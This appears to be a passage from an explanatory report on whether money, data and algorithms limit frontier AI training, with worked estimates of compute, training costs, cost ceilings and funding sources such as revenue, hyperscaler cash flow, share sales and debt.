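# Money, data and algorithms as limits on frontier AI development, and how to survey experts about them

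## What counts as a bottleneck, and how to tell whether one exists

In AI development, a bottleneck is an input whose scarcity slows progress at a given time, so that more of it would speed progress up more than extra amounts of the other inputs would. Most of the debate concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, has grown by a factor of four to five a year since 2010. Forecasts of AI progress tend to assume that this growth will continue. But it requires money and training data, and past progress also owed a good deal to better training methods, which may or may not keep coming. Any of these three inputs could run short while chips were still plentiful.

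### What a training run consumes

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build a model in stages that need different resources. Workers first collect and filter the data, which takes a lot of labour. In pre-training, the model then learns general patterns from billions or trillions of examples, over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training refines the result with curated examples, human feedback or automatically scored tasks, and it needs less computation but a great deal of skilled work. According to the report, the computation for a single frontier run has already cost about $500 million, and is projected to cost $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation.

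The run that produces the released model comes at the end of a longer process. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, lists what comes before it: experiments at various scales, the generation of synthetic data (training data that AI models produce), and models that the company never releases. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that final runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. A company short of chips could therefore cut its experiments and still complete its final run on time, but its methods would later improve more slowly.

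### Compute, parameters and tokens

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, a floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication. A parameter is one of the adjustable numbers inside a model, and a token is the unit of text that a language model reads, on average somewhat shorter than an English word. A simple rule connects the three:

**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens**

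The six is the sum of about two operations per parameter to make a prediction for each token and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Chinchilla, a language model from 2022, had 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens, so its training took about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

Training compute is easy to overestimate for newer models, because many are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters on any one token. The developer DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that its larger model has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active per token, and that it pre-trained this model on 33 trillion tokens. Using the active count gives about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which covers only pre-training. Using the total count would give 3.2 × 10^26, which is 33 times too high.

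A scaling law is an empirical formula that relates a model's performance to its size, its data or its compute. The usual measure of performance is loss, which is lower the better the model predicts the next token. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted this form, with N for parameters and D for tokens:

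**L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β**

E is the loss that would remain even for an ideal predictor, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the penalty for having too small a model, and the last is the penalty for having too little data. The formula also shows what a data limit would look like. If D stays fixed while N grows without end, the middle term vanishes and the loss settles at E + B/D^β. More chips cannot push it any lower. (The fit rests on runs that saw less than one full pass of their data, so it does not cover repeated text.)

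Compute-optimal training means choosing the number of parameters (N) and training tokens (D) that give the lowest loss for a fixed amount of compute. At that point, a 1% increase in either lowers the loss equally, so neither is scarce relative to the other. Using three methods, Hoffmann and colleagues found that the optimal amount of data grows as compute to the power 0.50, 0.51 or 0.54. This is roughly the square root of compute, so a hundred times the compute requires about ten times the data. They project that a model with 1 trillion parameters needs 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP and 21.2 trillion tokens, and one with 10 trillion needs 1.30 × 10^28 FLOP and 216.2 trillion tokens.

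The exponent matters a lot when compute grows by a large factor. If compute grows 10,000-fold, data must grow about 12-fold with an exponent of 0.27, 100-fold with 0.50 and 145-fold with 0.54. Kaplan and colleagues estimated it at 0.27 in 2020, which led developers to train very large models on little data. Hoffmann and colleagues trace the error partly to a training schedule that did not match the length of the runs. Their own result has held up fairly well. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on a broad exam-style test, against 60.0% for Gopher, a model four times its size trained with the same compute. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, notes that other groups have also found that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. One of those groups also found that better data lowers the best number of tokens per parameter.

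That number is about 20 in the original work, and developers now often go far above it on purpose. A small model is cheaper to run for millions of users, so it can pay to train it for longer than the compute-optimal rule advises. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) describes models of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters that were still improving after as many as 15 trillion tokens. For the smaller one that is nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter. To estimate data needs with any ratio r, rearrange the rule of six:

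**tokens ≈ √(r × compute / 6)**

At 10^26 FLOP, a ratio r of 20 tokens per parameter implies 18 trillion tokens of training data, and a ratio of 200 implies 58 trillion. The square-root rule holds as long as r stays constant, but if developers keep raising r, their demand for data will grow faster than the rule predicts. The ratio is also ambiguous for mixture-of-experts models, because it can be calculated from active or total parameters. DeepSeek's model was trained on about 670 tokens per active parameter but only 21 per total parameter.

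Bengio and colleagues point out that scaling laws have held across six orders of magnitude of model size but may fail beyond that range, and that they predict technical scores rather than usefulness. Their example is GPT-4.5, which improved about as much as scaling laws implied, but OpenAI discontinued it anyway.

### The doubling test

One way to find a bottleneck is to ask which input would speed progress most if it doubled tomorrow at no cost. The question must specify a developer (or the whole industry), a date and a measure of progress, because the answer can differ for each. It must also be about the next doubling, because compute may not be the scarcest input now even though it was decisive for the past ten years.

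Cunningham and colleagues propose asking managers at AI companies, in some form, how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. The answers reflect an elasticity, the percentage change in output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed.

A company's accounts can provide a rough check. If the company chooses its inputs to minimise cost, and doubling every input doubles its research effort, then each input's elasticity equals its share of spending. A laboratory that spent 60% of its research budget on compute would get about 0.6% more research effort from 1% more compute. Companies do make mistakes, but when they do, the shares still show what managers believe about their inputs.

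However, for a company that can buy as much as it likes of every input, the test simply identifies the largest item in the budget, and it would be odd to call that a shortage. So we also need to ask whether the developer could get more of the input at close to today's price. For example, developers took much of their human-written text from the public internet, so its share of spending is a poor guide to how much they would miss it.

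### Substitutes and complements

Whether a scarce input becomes a bottleneck depends on how well other inputs can replace it. Two inputs are substitutes if more of one makes up for less of the other, and complements if it does not. The elasticity of substitution measures this. It is the percentage by which a cost-minimising buyer changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. At zero, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Below one they are complements, and above one substitutes.

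Suppose a laboratory's output depends equally on compute and research staff, and that it starts with one unit of each and an output of 1. Its compute then rises tenfold while its staff stays the same. Under the standard formula for a constant elasticity of substitution, this is what happens next:

| Elasticity of substitution | Output after 10× compute | Gain from now doubling compute | Gain from now doubling staff |
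|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 5% | 83% |
| 1 | 3.2 | 41% | 41% |
| 2 | 4.3 | 73% | 21% |

Scarcity alone does not make an input a bottleneck. If the elasticity of substitution between compute and staff is 0.5, the laboratory has a severe staff bottleneck, and its output never exceeds 2, however much compute it adds. If the elasticity is 2, staff is just as scarce, but the laboratory does better to buy still more compute.

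The example also shows a weakness in the doubling test. At the balanced starting point, doubling compute adds 33% to output if the elasticity is 0.5 and 46% if it is 2, and nobody can guess research productivity precisely enough to tell these apart. Questions about a tenfold change separate the cases much better. Real data have not settled the elasticity between compute and research labour. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated it at either 2.58 or roughly zero, depending on how they set up the estimate. Some models assume an answer. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, treats research tasks as complements.

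### Stopping, slowing and costing more

People who say that AI will "hit a bottleneck" may be making any of three very different forecasts: that growth will stop, that it will slow down, or that it will continue at a higher price. Bengio and colleagues use OECD scenarios for 2030 that distinguish stalled progress from slower progress, with a historical parallel for each. Passenger aircraft got faster from 1930 to 1960, and then their speed levelled off at about 500 knots. Antibiotic discovery continued more slowly after its golden era ended in the 1960s, because researchers had already found the easy ones.

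Growth can slow sharply and still be fast. Training compute that grows fivefold a year increases 125-fold in three years; if it grows 2.5-fold a year, it still increases about 16-fold. Growth in one quantity can also continue after growth in another stops. If the industry's yearly spending on chips stopped growing, the stock of chips would still grow for years, and each new generation of chips would provide more compute per dollar. For this reason, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) predicts no "wall" in 2029, even if frontier developers' compute growth slows.

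According to the same analysis, the cost of renting an AI chip for an hour rose by about 30% in early 2026, while OpenAI and Anthropic were on course for roughly another fourfold increase in computing power over the year. A price rise is evidence of scarcity and may be an early sign of a slowdown, but in this case the buyers paid more and kept growing.

### Why money is a separate question from chips

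Money buys the chips, staff and data used in training, so a funding limit first appears as a shortage of one of these, most likely chips. That shortage can occur even when suppliers have chips to sell. Including money in the doubling test alongside the other inputs would also bias the result toward money, because a doubled budget can double everything that is for sale. A better question is what a developer would do with twice the budget at current prices, and whether sellers could deliver.

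Rents help distinguish a shortage of chips from a shortage of funding. Rents rise and customers queue when chips are short, whereas a funding shortage should lower rents and leave data centre owners looking for tenants. The 30% rise in rents in 2026 fits a shortage of chips, and Epoch AI names Anthropic and OpenAI as the most likely cause.

But when a shortage of chips limits the industry as a whole, a single company may be limited by money instead. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, with OpenAI using 10% to 15%. A developer with enough money can outbid other users for the rest. Anthropic did something similar when it agreed to rent one entire data centre and part of another from its competitor xAI, for up to $15 billion a year.

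This room for expansion will not last if the leaders keep outgrowing everyone else. In Epoch AI's illustration, two companies start with a combined 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, they can grow only about as fast as the industry makes chips, and extra money must first pay for new production capacity.

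Funding can also change faster than factory capacity can. Investors can change their minds within a quarter, and Cunningham and colleagues note that outside investment, rather than revenue, pays for most of what the laboratories spend.

### Chip production and electric power

An estimate of the limits from money, data and methods can assume that chip manufacturing and electric power are plentiful. Both still matter when comparing limits, because the first limit to arrive makes the later ones irrelevant for the time being. For example, if a lack of electricity had already halted the growth of training runs in 2029, a shortage of text in 2032 would matter little. Epoch AI's 2024 study of limits to 2030 compared constraints in this way, and Bengio and colleagues conclude that compute per frontier model could keep growing at current rates until around 2030 without fundamental bottlenecks in chip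 manufacturing or energy.

Physical supply is growing fast, though more slowly than the leading developers have been. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and the record for the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months. Developers need those chips both to train models and to run them for users. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the number of tokens the world can serve to users is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand is growing about tenfold. Opposition from residents also led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to a count that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

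## Projecting what it will cost to train a frontier model

Projecting the cost of training requires a present cost and a yearly growth rate. The present cost is hard to establish because estimates count different things. Two correct figures for the same model can differ more than tenfold if one covers only the final training run and the other includes experiments, salaries or the full price of the hardware.

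### Renting or owning the chips

The simplest method treats all the chips as rented:

**cost = chip-hours × price per chip-hour**

Epoch AI estimated the cost of training OpenAI's GPT-4.5 by multiplying chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) by the price per chip-hour. It used a low and a high value for each input: 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, 90 to 165 days, and $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Middle values give about 185 million chip-hours and a cost of about $390 million. The run would have cost $130 million with all three inputs at their low values and $1.2 billion with all three at their high values.

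Often nobody outside the company knows how many chips it used. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, start from training compute instead:

**chip-hours = training compute / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600)**

Peak speed is measured in FLOP per second, and utilisation is the fraction of it that the chips achieve in practice. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 15% to 35% for pre-training, on chips with a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second. At 25%, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes 112 million chip-hours, which cost $225 million at $2 each. Across the assumed ranges of utilisation and price, the same run could cost from $120 million to $560 million.

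The estimate is less certain when much of a model's training is reinforcement learning, meaning trial and error on automatically scored tasks. Much of the training time then goes to generating attempts, which uses the chips less efficiently. Denain and Wu give a chip utilisation of 5% to 20% for this stage in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix, so the cost per useful operation is uncertain by a large factor.

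The price per chip-hour also depends on the contract. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, asked cloud providers for quotes and found that large customers can pay well below the list price, so they used the rate for a three-year commitment. Anthropic buys short-term capacity when demand exceeds what it has reserved, and typically pays more per unit for it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

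For a company that owns its chips, the cost of a run is the value that the chips lose while it lasts. Cottier and colleagues assume that this loss comes from technical progress, because better chips keep arriving and warranties cover most failures. In their model a chip keeps about 72% of its value after a year, which leads to this approximation:

**hardware cost ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours / 8,760) × 0.32**

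A year has 8,760 hours, and the yearly depreciation rate is 0.32. Energy is an additional cost, calculated by multiplying chip-hours by the rated power per chip, the average share of that power the chips draw (about 75% for Nvidia's), an overhead factor for cooling and power distribution (1.1 to 1.25), and the price of electricity.

Cost estimates based on rental prices were about twice as high on average as those from the ownership method. Cottier and colleagues prefer the ownership method because developers usually own their hardware or have private deals for it. That reasoning is now less convincing for OpenAI and Anthropic, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes as owning very little of the hardware they use. Their real costs therefore include the hardware owner's profit margin and the cost of the building.

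The few checks against known costs are also a reason for caution. Meta's OPT-175B, a language model whose developers published their logbook, cost $1.98 million to train. Cottier and colleagues estimated $1.5 million with their rental method and $0.7 million with their ownership method. They consider their ownership estimates accurate to within a factor of three or four for models trained on ordinary AI chips.

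### One model, many prices

Suppose the earlier run of 10^26 FLOP used 50,000 chips for 94 days. Each chip cost $40,000, including its share of the server and network, and was a year old when training began. It drew up to 1.3 kilowatts, and electricity cost 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. These inputs are invented, but the multipliers for experiments, staff and total research come from the estimates discussed in this section.

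| What the figure includes | Cost |
|---|---|
| Final run, on owned chips, with energy | $130 million |
| Final run, on rented chips | $225 million |
| Owned chips and energy, with experiments and failed runs (2.2 times the final run) | $285 million |
| The same, with staff at 40% of the total | $475 million |
| Buying all 50,000 chips | $2.0 billion |
| All research compute, rented, at a company where final runs are 10% of it | $2.25 billion |

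The largest figure is 17 times the smallest, and the spread is similar for real models. For GPT-4, Cottier and colleagues estimate $40 million for the final training run, $90 million for hardware over the model's whole development, and $800 million to buy the hardware it was trained on.

Staff costs are the least certain part of these totals. Cottier and colleagues counted the contributors named in each model's paper, assumed that a typical contributor spent a fifth of their working time on the model, and set median pay at $330,000 a year. By this estimate, staff made up 29% to 49% of the development cost of four models. The range falls to 19% to 33% if pay in company shares is excluded.

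Different questions call for different cost figures. The purchase price shows how much capital a newcomer must raise, but it leaves out the building. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives a typical up-front cost of $38 billion for a whole one-gigawatt data centre. The cost of the final run is better for comparing models over time, as long as the method stays the same. Someone who wants to know when a company will run out of money needs its total spending.

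### Most research compute goes to other work

Using evidence from older models, Cottier and colleagues estimated that developing a model took 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run, with a median of 2.2. The smaller versions of GPT-3 alone added at least 14% to the compute of the main run, and the developers of OPT-175B put their total cost at about twice that of the largest run.

Newer estimates for entire companies are much higher. Denain and Wu compared final runs with all spending on research compute at three developers:

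| Company | Research compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to autumn 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu matched each spending period with the models released about a quarter later, and estimated the cost of those models' final runs. Nobody outside the companies knows how they split the rest between experiments, synthetic data and other work. Even the total for that other work is uncertain, because it is calculated by subtracting the estimated cost of the final runs from the disclosed spending.

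Part of the gap between 2.2 times and 10 times comes from a difference in scope. A company's research budget also covers models it abandons and ideas it may use years later, while Cottier and colleagues' multiplier was meant to cover the work on one model. Companies may also experiment more than they used to, but these figures are not enough to determine how much more.

Each share has its own weakness. The figures for OpenAI's spending come from documents that journalists saw, which included projections for the last months of 2024. Epoch AI also had to guess over how many years OpenAI spreads its research compute costs. For MiniMax, a single video model accounts for about 40% of the estimated training cost, and leaving it out lowers the share to about 12%. Experiments also tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so the final runs' share of computing operations is probably higher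 than their share of spending.

The split also matters for competitors. A company that copies methods others have proven should need fewer experiments, and could reach a similar result for a fraction of the leader's budget. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea, but Z.ai's share does not. Denain and Wu draw no firm conclusion from three companies.

### Two earlier projections and what happened

Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), asked how long the growth in training compute could last. OpenAI researchers had found in 2018 that the compute of the largest runs was doubling every 3.4 months, which is about 11.5-fold a year. Lohn and Musser extended that trend and priced it at Google's rental rates, assuming at first that prices would stay constant. The trendline cost passed $450 million at the end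 of 2021 and kept going:

| Benchmark | Its cost | Trendline reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| National Ignition Facility | $3.5 billion | October 2022 |
| Search for the Higgs boson | $13.25 billion | May 2023 |
| A year of the Apollo programme, as a share of today's economy | $450 billion | October 2024 |
| US gross domestic product | – | June 2026 |

Lohn and Musser did not expect anyone to spend such sums on one model. They concluded that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest, and perhaps already had. GPT-3, released in 2020, used less than a fifth of the compute that the trendline implied for that date.

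Lohn and Musser were right that the trend would break. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the trendline cost had been above $3.5 billion for five months, but Cottier and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 cost $40 million. Lohn and Musser also expected progress to rely more on better algorithms than on adding compute, and the record on that is mixed. Training compute kept growing four- to fivefold a year, which is much slower than 11.5-fold but still very fast. Their calculation could rule out the old growth rate but did not estimate what rate would follow.

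Cottier and colleagues estimated the cost of the final training run for 41 models released up to the end of 2023, each among the ten most compute-intensive at its release. Fitting a constant growth rate, they found that costs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 (90% confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9). The growth rate was 2.5-fold when they used rental prices. Starting from GPT-4's $40 million, they projected that the costliest publicly announced run would reach about $1 billion by the start of 2027.

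The newest comparable series, in Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, is lower. It uses Epoch AI's database to plot the cost of the most expensive training run to date. By July 2026 that cost had risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4, to about $400 million in 2023 dollars. Growth of 2.4-fold a year would have brought it to about $740 million. Actual growth was about 2.0-fold a year, at the bottom edge of the confidence interval. To reach $1 billion on schedule, the record cost would have to rise another 2.5-fold in half a year.

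This is weak evidence against the 2.4 figure, though. The gap is less than a factor of two, which is smaller than the error that Cottier and colleagues allow for a single model. Developers also disclose little about their largest runs, so the database may be missing an expensive one.

Industry insiders have not obviously forecast costs better. Cottier and colleagues cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in April 2024 that developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single training run that year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's final training runs from 2024 cost about $500 million combined. Amodei may have been too early, or he may have been counting more than the final run.

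### GPT-5 and the break in the trend

OpenAI used to give each new generation of GPT models about 100 times the training compute of the last. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP of pre-training to keep up this pattern. That would have cost about $2.2 billion at the rental price and utilisation used above. GPT-5 probably took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5.

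Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop in compute to a change in methods. Until 2024, most language models received about 100 times as much compute in pre-training as in post-training. Developers then made post-training much more productive by training models to reason at length before they answer. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these techniques could cut the pre-training needed for a given performance about tenfold. For example, a model trained with them on $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could match an earlier model that used $200 million and $2 million.

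OpenAI could have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, because post-training at that size requires many experiments and a lot of suitable data, and competitors were already ahead in programming. So OpenAI pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model.

OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. GPT-5 therefore probably took more total compute than GPT-4.5, even though its final training run was smaller. A forecaster who tracked only final runs would have seen compute fall while spending on research compute was rising.

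Epoch AI expected the decline to be temporary. Post-training compute was growing so fast that it would soon make up a large part of the total, and then it could grow only as fast as the whole budget. GPT-6 would therefore probably need more compute than GPT-4.5. Poleg's series ends in July 2026, too early to test this.

Total spending has continued to grow faster than the cost of the largest known run. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. It also reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* puts that spending at $7.33 billion for 2025, more than half of the company's operating expenses.

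These totals include the cost of serving customers, so some of the growth reflects sales. But at Anthropic, research spending has grown faster than the total. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, about five times as much as a year earlier. Even if we double Poleg's figure of $400 million for the costliest known training run by any developer, to account for rental prices, it is less than 14% of that amount.

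### How long until the cost reaches a ceiling

Suppose that a cost starts at c and multiplies by g every year. After t years it is c × g^t. Setting this equal to a ceiling C and solving for t gives:

**years until the ceiling = ln(C / c) / ln(g)**

In a hypothetical case where training costs $1 billion now and the cost grows 2.4-fold a year, it would reach a ceiling of $100 billion in ln(100) / ln(2.4) years, or about 5.3 years. Doubling the ceiling to $200 billion would add only about 9.5 months, the time the cost takes to double at this growth rate.

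| Yearly growth factor | Years from $1 billion to $100 billion | Months added by doubling the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 11.4 | 20.5 |
| 2.0 | 6.6 | 12.0 |
| 2.4 | 5.3 | 9.5 |
| 2.9 | 4.3 | 7.8 |
| 4.0 | 3.3 | 6.0 |

If the cost of training at least doubles every year, two people who agree on its growth rate but disagree by a factor of two about how much money investors would provide should still agree to within a year on when the cost will reach that limit. This is useful because nobody knows the limit precisely. It also explains why Lohn and Musser could dismiss the objection that computing gets cheaper. Even if compute per dollar doubled every two years, their trendline would cross US GDP only 11 months later.

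But the same argument applies to the starting cost, where the errors can be much larger than a factor of two. In the example with 50,000 chips, the highest figure was 17 times the lowest, and switching between them moves the date by 3.3 years if costs grow 2.4-fold a year. The present cost and the ceiling must therefore cover the same things. If the ceiling is what a company can raise for all its research, comparing it with the cost of a final run alone will put the date years too late.

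The growth rate matters even more. Lohn and Musser's trendline rises a thousandfold, from $450 million to the $450 billion of the Apollo comparison. That rise takes 2.8 years at 11.5-fold annual growth and 7.9 years at 2.4-fold. Their projected date barely depended on the ceiling or the price of chips, but that did not make it a good forecast, because the growth rate had already changed.

There is also reason to expect growth to slow before it reaches any ceiling, because larger investments take longer to carry out. Epoch AI estimates that a laboratory can rent up to $30 million of chips almost at once, but that a $3 billion data centre takes one to two years to build and a project of $10 billion to $30 billion takes two to three. If the cost in the invented case grows 2.4-fold a year up to $10 billion and 1.5-fold after that, it takes 8.3 years to reach $100 billion instead of 5.3, and doubling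 the ceiling adds more than 20 months. The height of the ceiling therefore makes little difference to the timing only if growth is assumed to stay fast until the ceiling is reached.

The ceiling can move as well. If it grows by a factor h each year, for instance because AI companies' revenue grows, the formula becomes:

**years until the ceiling = ln(C / c) / ln(g / h)**

In the invented case, the cost takes 9.8 years to reach a ceiling that starts at $100 billion and grows 1.5-fold a year. If the ceiling grows at least as fast as the cost, the cost never reaches it. A forecaster then learns little from the ceiling's present size and should study what makes it grow.

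Even after the cost of training reaches a fixed ceiling, better chips would still increase training compute by about 38% a year, assuming the rate of progress that Cottier and colleagues use for depreciation.

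## Estimating how much money will be available

Training costs can keep growing until they reach the most developers can pay, so a forecast needs an estimate of that limit. The money comes from developers' own revenue, large cloud companies' cash flow, share sales, ordinary corporate debt, and borrowing kept off the cloud companies' balance sheets.

Adding these up would overstate the total, because the same money can pass through several of them. When Anthropic rents chips from Amazon, its payment becomes part of Amazon's revenue, which Amazon can spend on more chips. Some money even returns to the company that spent it. According to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), Anthropic's plans for its stock-market flotation included private sales of $26 billion in shares to companies such as Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, and Anthropic spends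 heavily on Google's computing capacity. It is safer to count money at only one point in the chain, such as what developers can spend on compute in a year or what cloud companies can spend on data centres.

### Developers' revenue

A company can pay for compute out of revenue year after year without taking on debt or new shareholders. The most it can spend this way is what customers will pay, minus staff and other non-compute costs. The figures to watch are quarterly revenue and the share of it spent on compute.

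Anthropic started 2026 with quarterly revenue of $4.7 billion. That figure more than doubled to $11.6 billion in the second quarter, then rose 47% to $17 billion in the third. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* treats the cause of this slowdown in growth as the biggest open question about the company's finances, because demand for its programming tools may be nearing saturation. Growth may also have slowed because Anthropic ran out of computers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* reports that customer demand exceeded the company's capacity in the third quarter, so it bought $5 billion of expensive short-term capacity. Growth has not obviously slowed further since then. Annualised revenue, which scales recent sales up to a full year, rose by $10 billion in October to $81 billion, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion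 in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). Three months at that growth rate would again add nearly 50%.

Anthropic spends more than half of this revenue on compute and infrastructure. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that these expenses rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, in the first nine months of 2026, which implies a total of about $18.8 billion, or 57% of revenue. The third-quarter operating loss of $567 million makes the company's finances look worse than they were, because it included a $2 billion non-cash charge for a donation-matching programme. The net loss of $23.3 billion is even less useful for estimating available money, because most of the net loss for the year so far came from changes in the accounting value of convertible notes and similar contracts.

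OpenAI's revenue is harder to establish, because the company has not published comparable accounts. Axios reported in late September 2026 that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion. According to a source cited in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*, OpenAI told investors in October that the figure was $50 billion and would reach $70 billion by the end of the year. Part of the gap may come from different ways of counting sales through partners. When a cloud company sells access to OpenAI's models and keeps a cut, the revenue figure can include everything the customer pays or only what reaches OpenAI. The second measure is the right one for estimating what OpenAI can spend, so $50 billion is the safer figure.

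### The cloud companies' cash flow

Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle build much of the computing capacity that AI developers use. Their operating cash flow is the cash their businesses generate before any investment. Their capital expenditure is what they spend on long-lived assets, now mainly data centres and chips. Once capital expenditure exceeds operating cash flow, they have to use savings or raise money from outside, so the ratio between the two is important to track.

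Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, studies who pays for the data centres and who bears the risk. In the September version of his paper, he finds that the five companies' combined capital expenditure will exceed their operating cash flow for the first time in 2026. The Irish Times' *Are we ready for the AI bubble bursting?* (2026) gives the figures behind this finding:

| | 2020 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) |
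|---|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure | $97 billion | $416 billion | $801 billion |
| Operating cash flow | $252 billion | $603 billion | $708 billion |
| Ratio | 38% | 69% | 113% |

The companies differ widely from the average. Oracle will spend 138% more than its cash flow and Amazon 36% more, while Microsoft and Alphabet will spend slightly less than they generate over the year.

Epoch AI reached a similar result by fitting trends to quarterly accounts. Since 2023, capital expenditure has grown about 70% a year and operating cash flow about 23%. On these trends, capital expenditure overtakes operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. For Alphabet, the trend put this point in early 2027, but the company reached it sooner. Ma (2026), in *AI boom hits a wall on Wall Street*, reports that Alphabet's cash flow after investment was already negative and fell further in the third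 quarter of 2026.

The five companies can keep building even when their capital expenditure exceeds their cash flow. All five are profitable, partly because accounting rules spread the cost of a data centre over its working life. But the two growth rates give a rough idea of what would happen if the companies could no longer raise outside money. Capital expenditure would first have to fall to the level of cash flow, and could then grow about 23% a year instead of 70%.

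The total also overstates what is available for AI. The five companies were already spending about $150 billion a year in 2022 and 2023, much of it on warehouses, offices and ordinary cloud services (Wachter and Wachter, 2026, *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*).

Estimates of the future gap vary a lot. An equity analyst quoted in *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (Saxena, 2026) expects the four largest companies, excluding Oracle, to invest $1.8 trillion through 2028, about $600 billion more than they generate. But Wachter and Wachter's figures for the same four companies total almost $1.7 trillion for 2026 and 2027 alone, so the gap will probably be larger than $600 billion unless spending collapses in 2028.

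### Selling shares

A company never has to repay money from a share sale, but its existing owners give up part of the future profits. The most it can raise is roughly its valuation multiplied by the fraction of the company that the owners will give up. The price that new investors pay is therefore the key figure for estimating how much it can raise.

Anthropic's flotation in November 2026 was the largest on record. Together with the private sale, it raised $107.3 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, counting stock options and similar claims, so investors received about 7% of the company. At half the valuation, investors would have received about 14% of the company for the same sum. About $2 billion of the total went to the founders, who sold some of their own shares.

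Owners are often reluctant to sell more shares because they could lose control, but this matters less at Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven founders gets 50.1% of the votes on most matters, no matter how many ordinary shares exist. A separate trust can elect most of the directors.

Valuations can change quickly, though. In early October, prospective buyers thought Anthropic might be worth up to $2 trillion. By early November, after the Nasdaq 100 share index had fallen 6.4% in a day, they were discussing $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion, according to The Paypers. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, had warned in January that selling shares might be a slow and expensive way to pay for data centres. Companies can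 sell large amounts of shares only when markets are favourable, which may not be when they need the money for construction.

### Corporate debt

Companies with strong credit ratings can borrow cheaply by selling bonds. A company's rating falls if its debt grows too large relative to its earnings, which limits how much it can borrow on these terms. The figures to watch are the ratio of debt to earnings and the extra interest that investors demand over government bonds.

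Aldasoro and colleagues describe how the large technology companies, which used to borrow much less than others because profits paid for their investments, are turning to debt. Debt lets them spread the cost of a data centre over the years in which it earns money. That works better for the building than for the computing equipment inside it. Kshirsagar (2026), in *Does the Current AI Buildout Depend on an Automation Agenda?*, cites an estimate that this equipment costs three to four times as much as the building, and notes that cloud companies expect their servers to last only five or six years.

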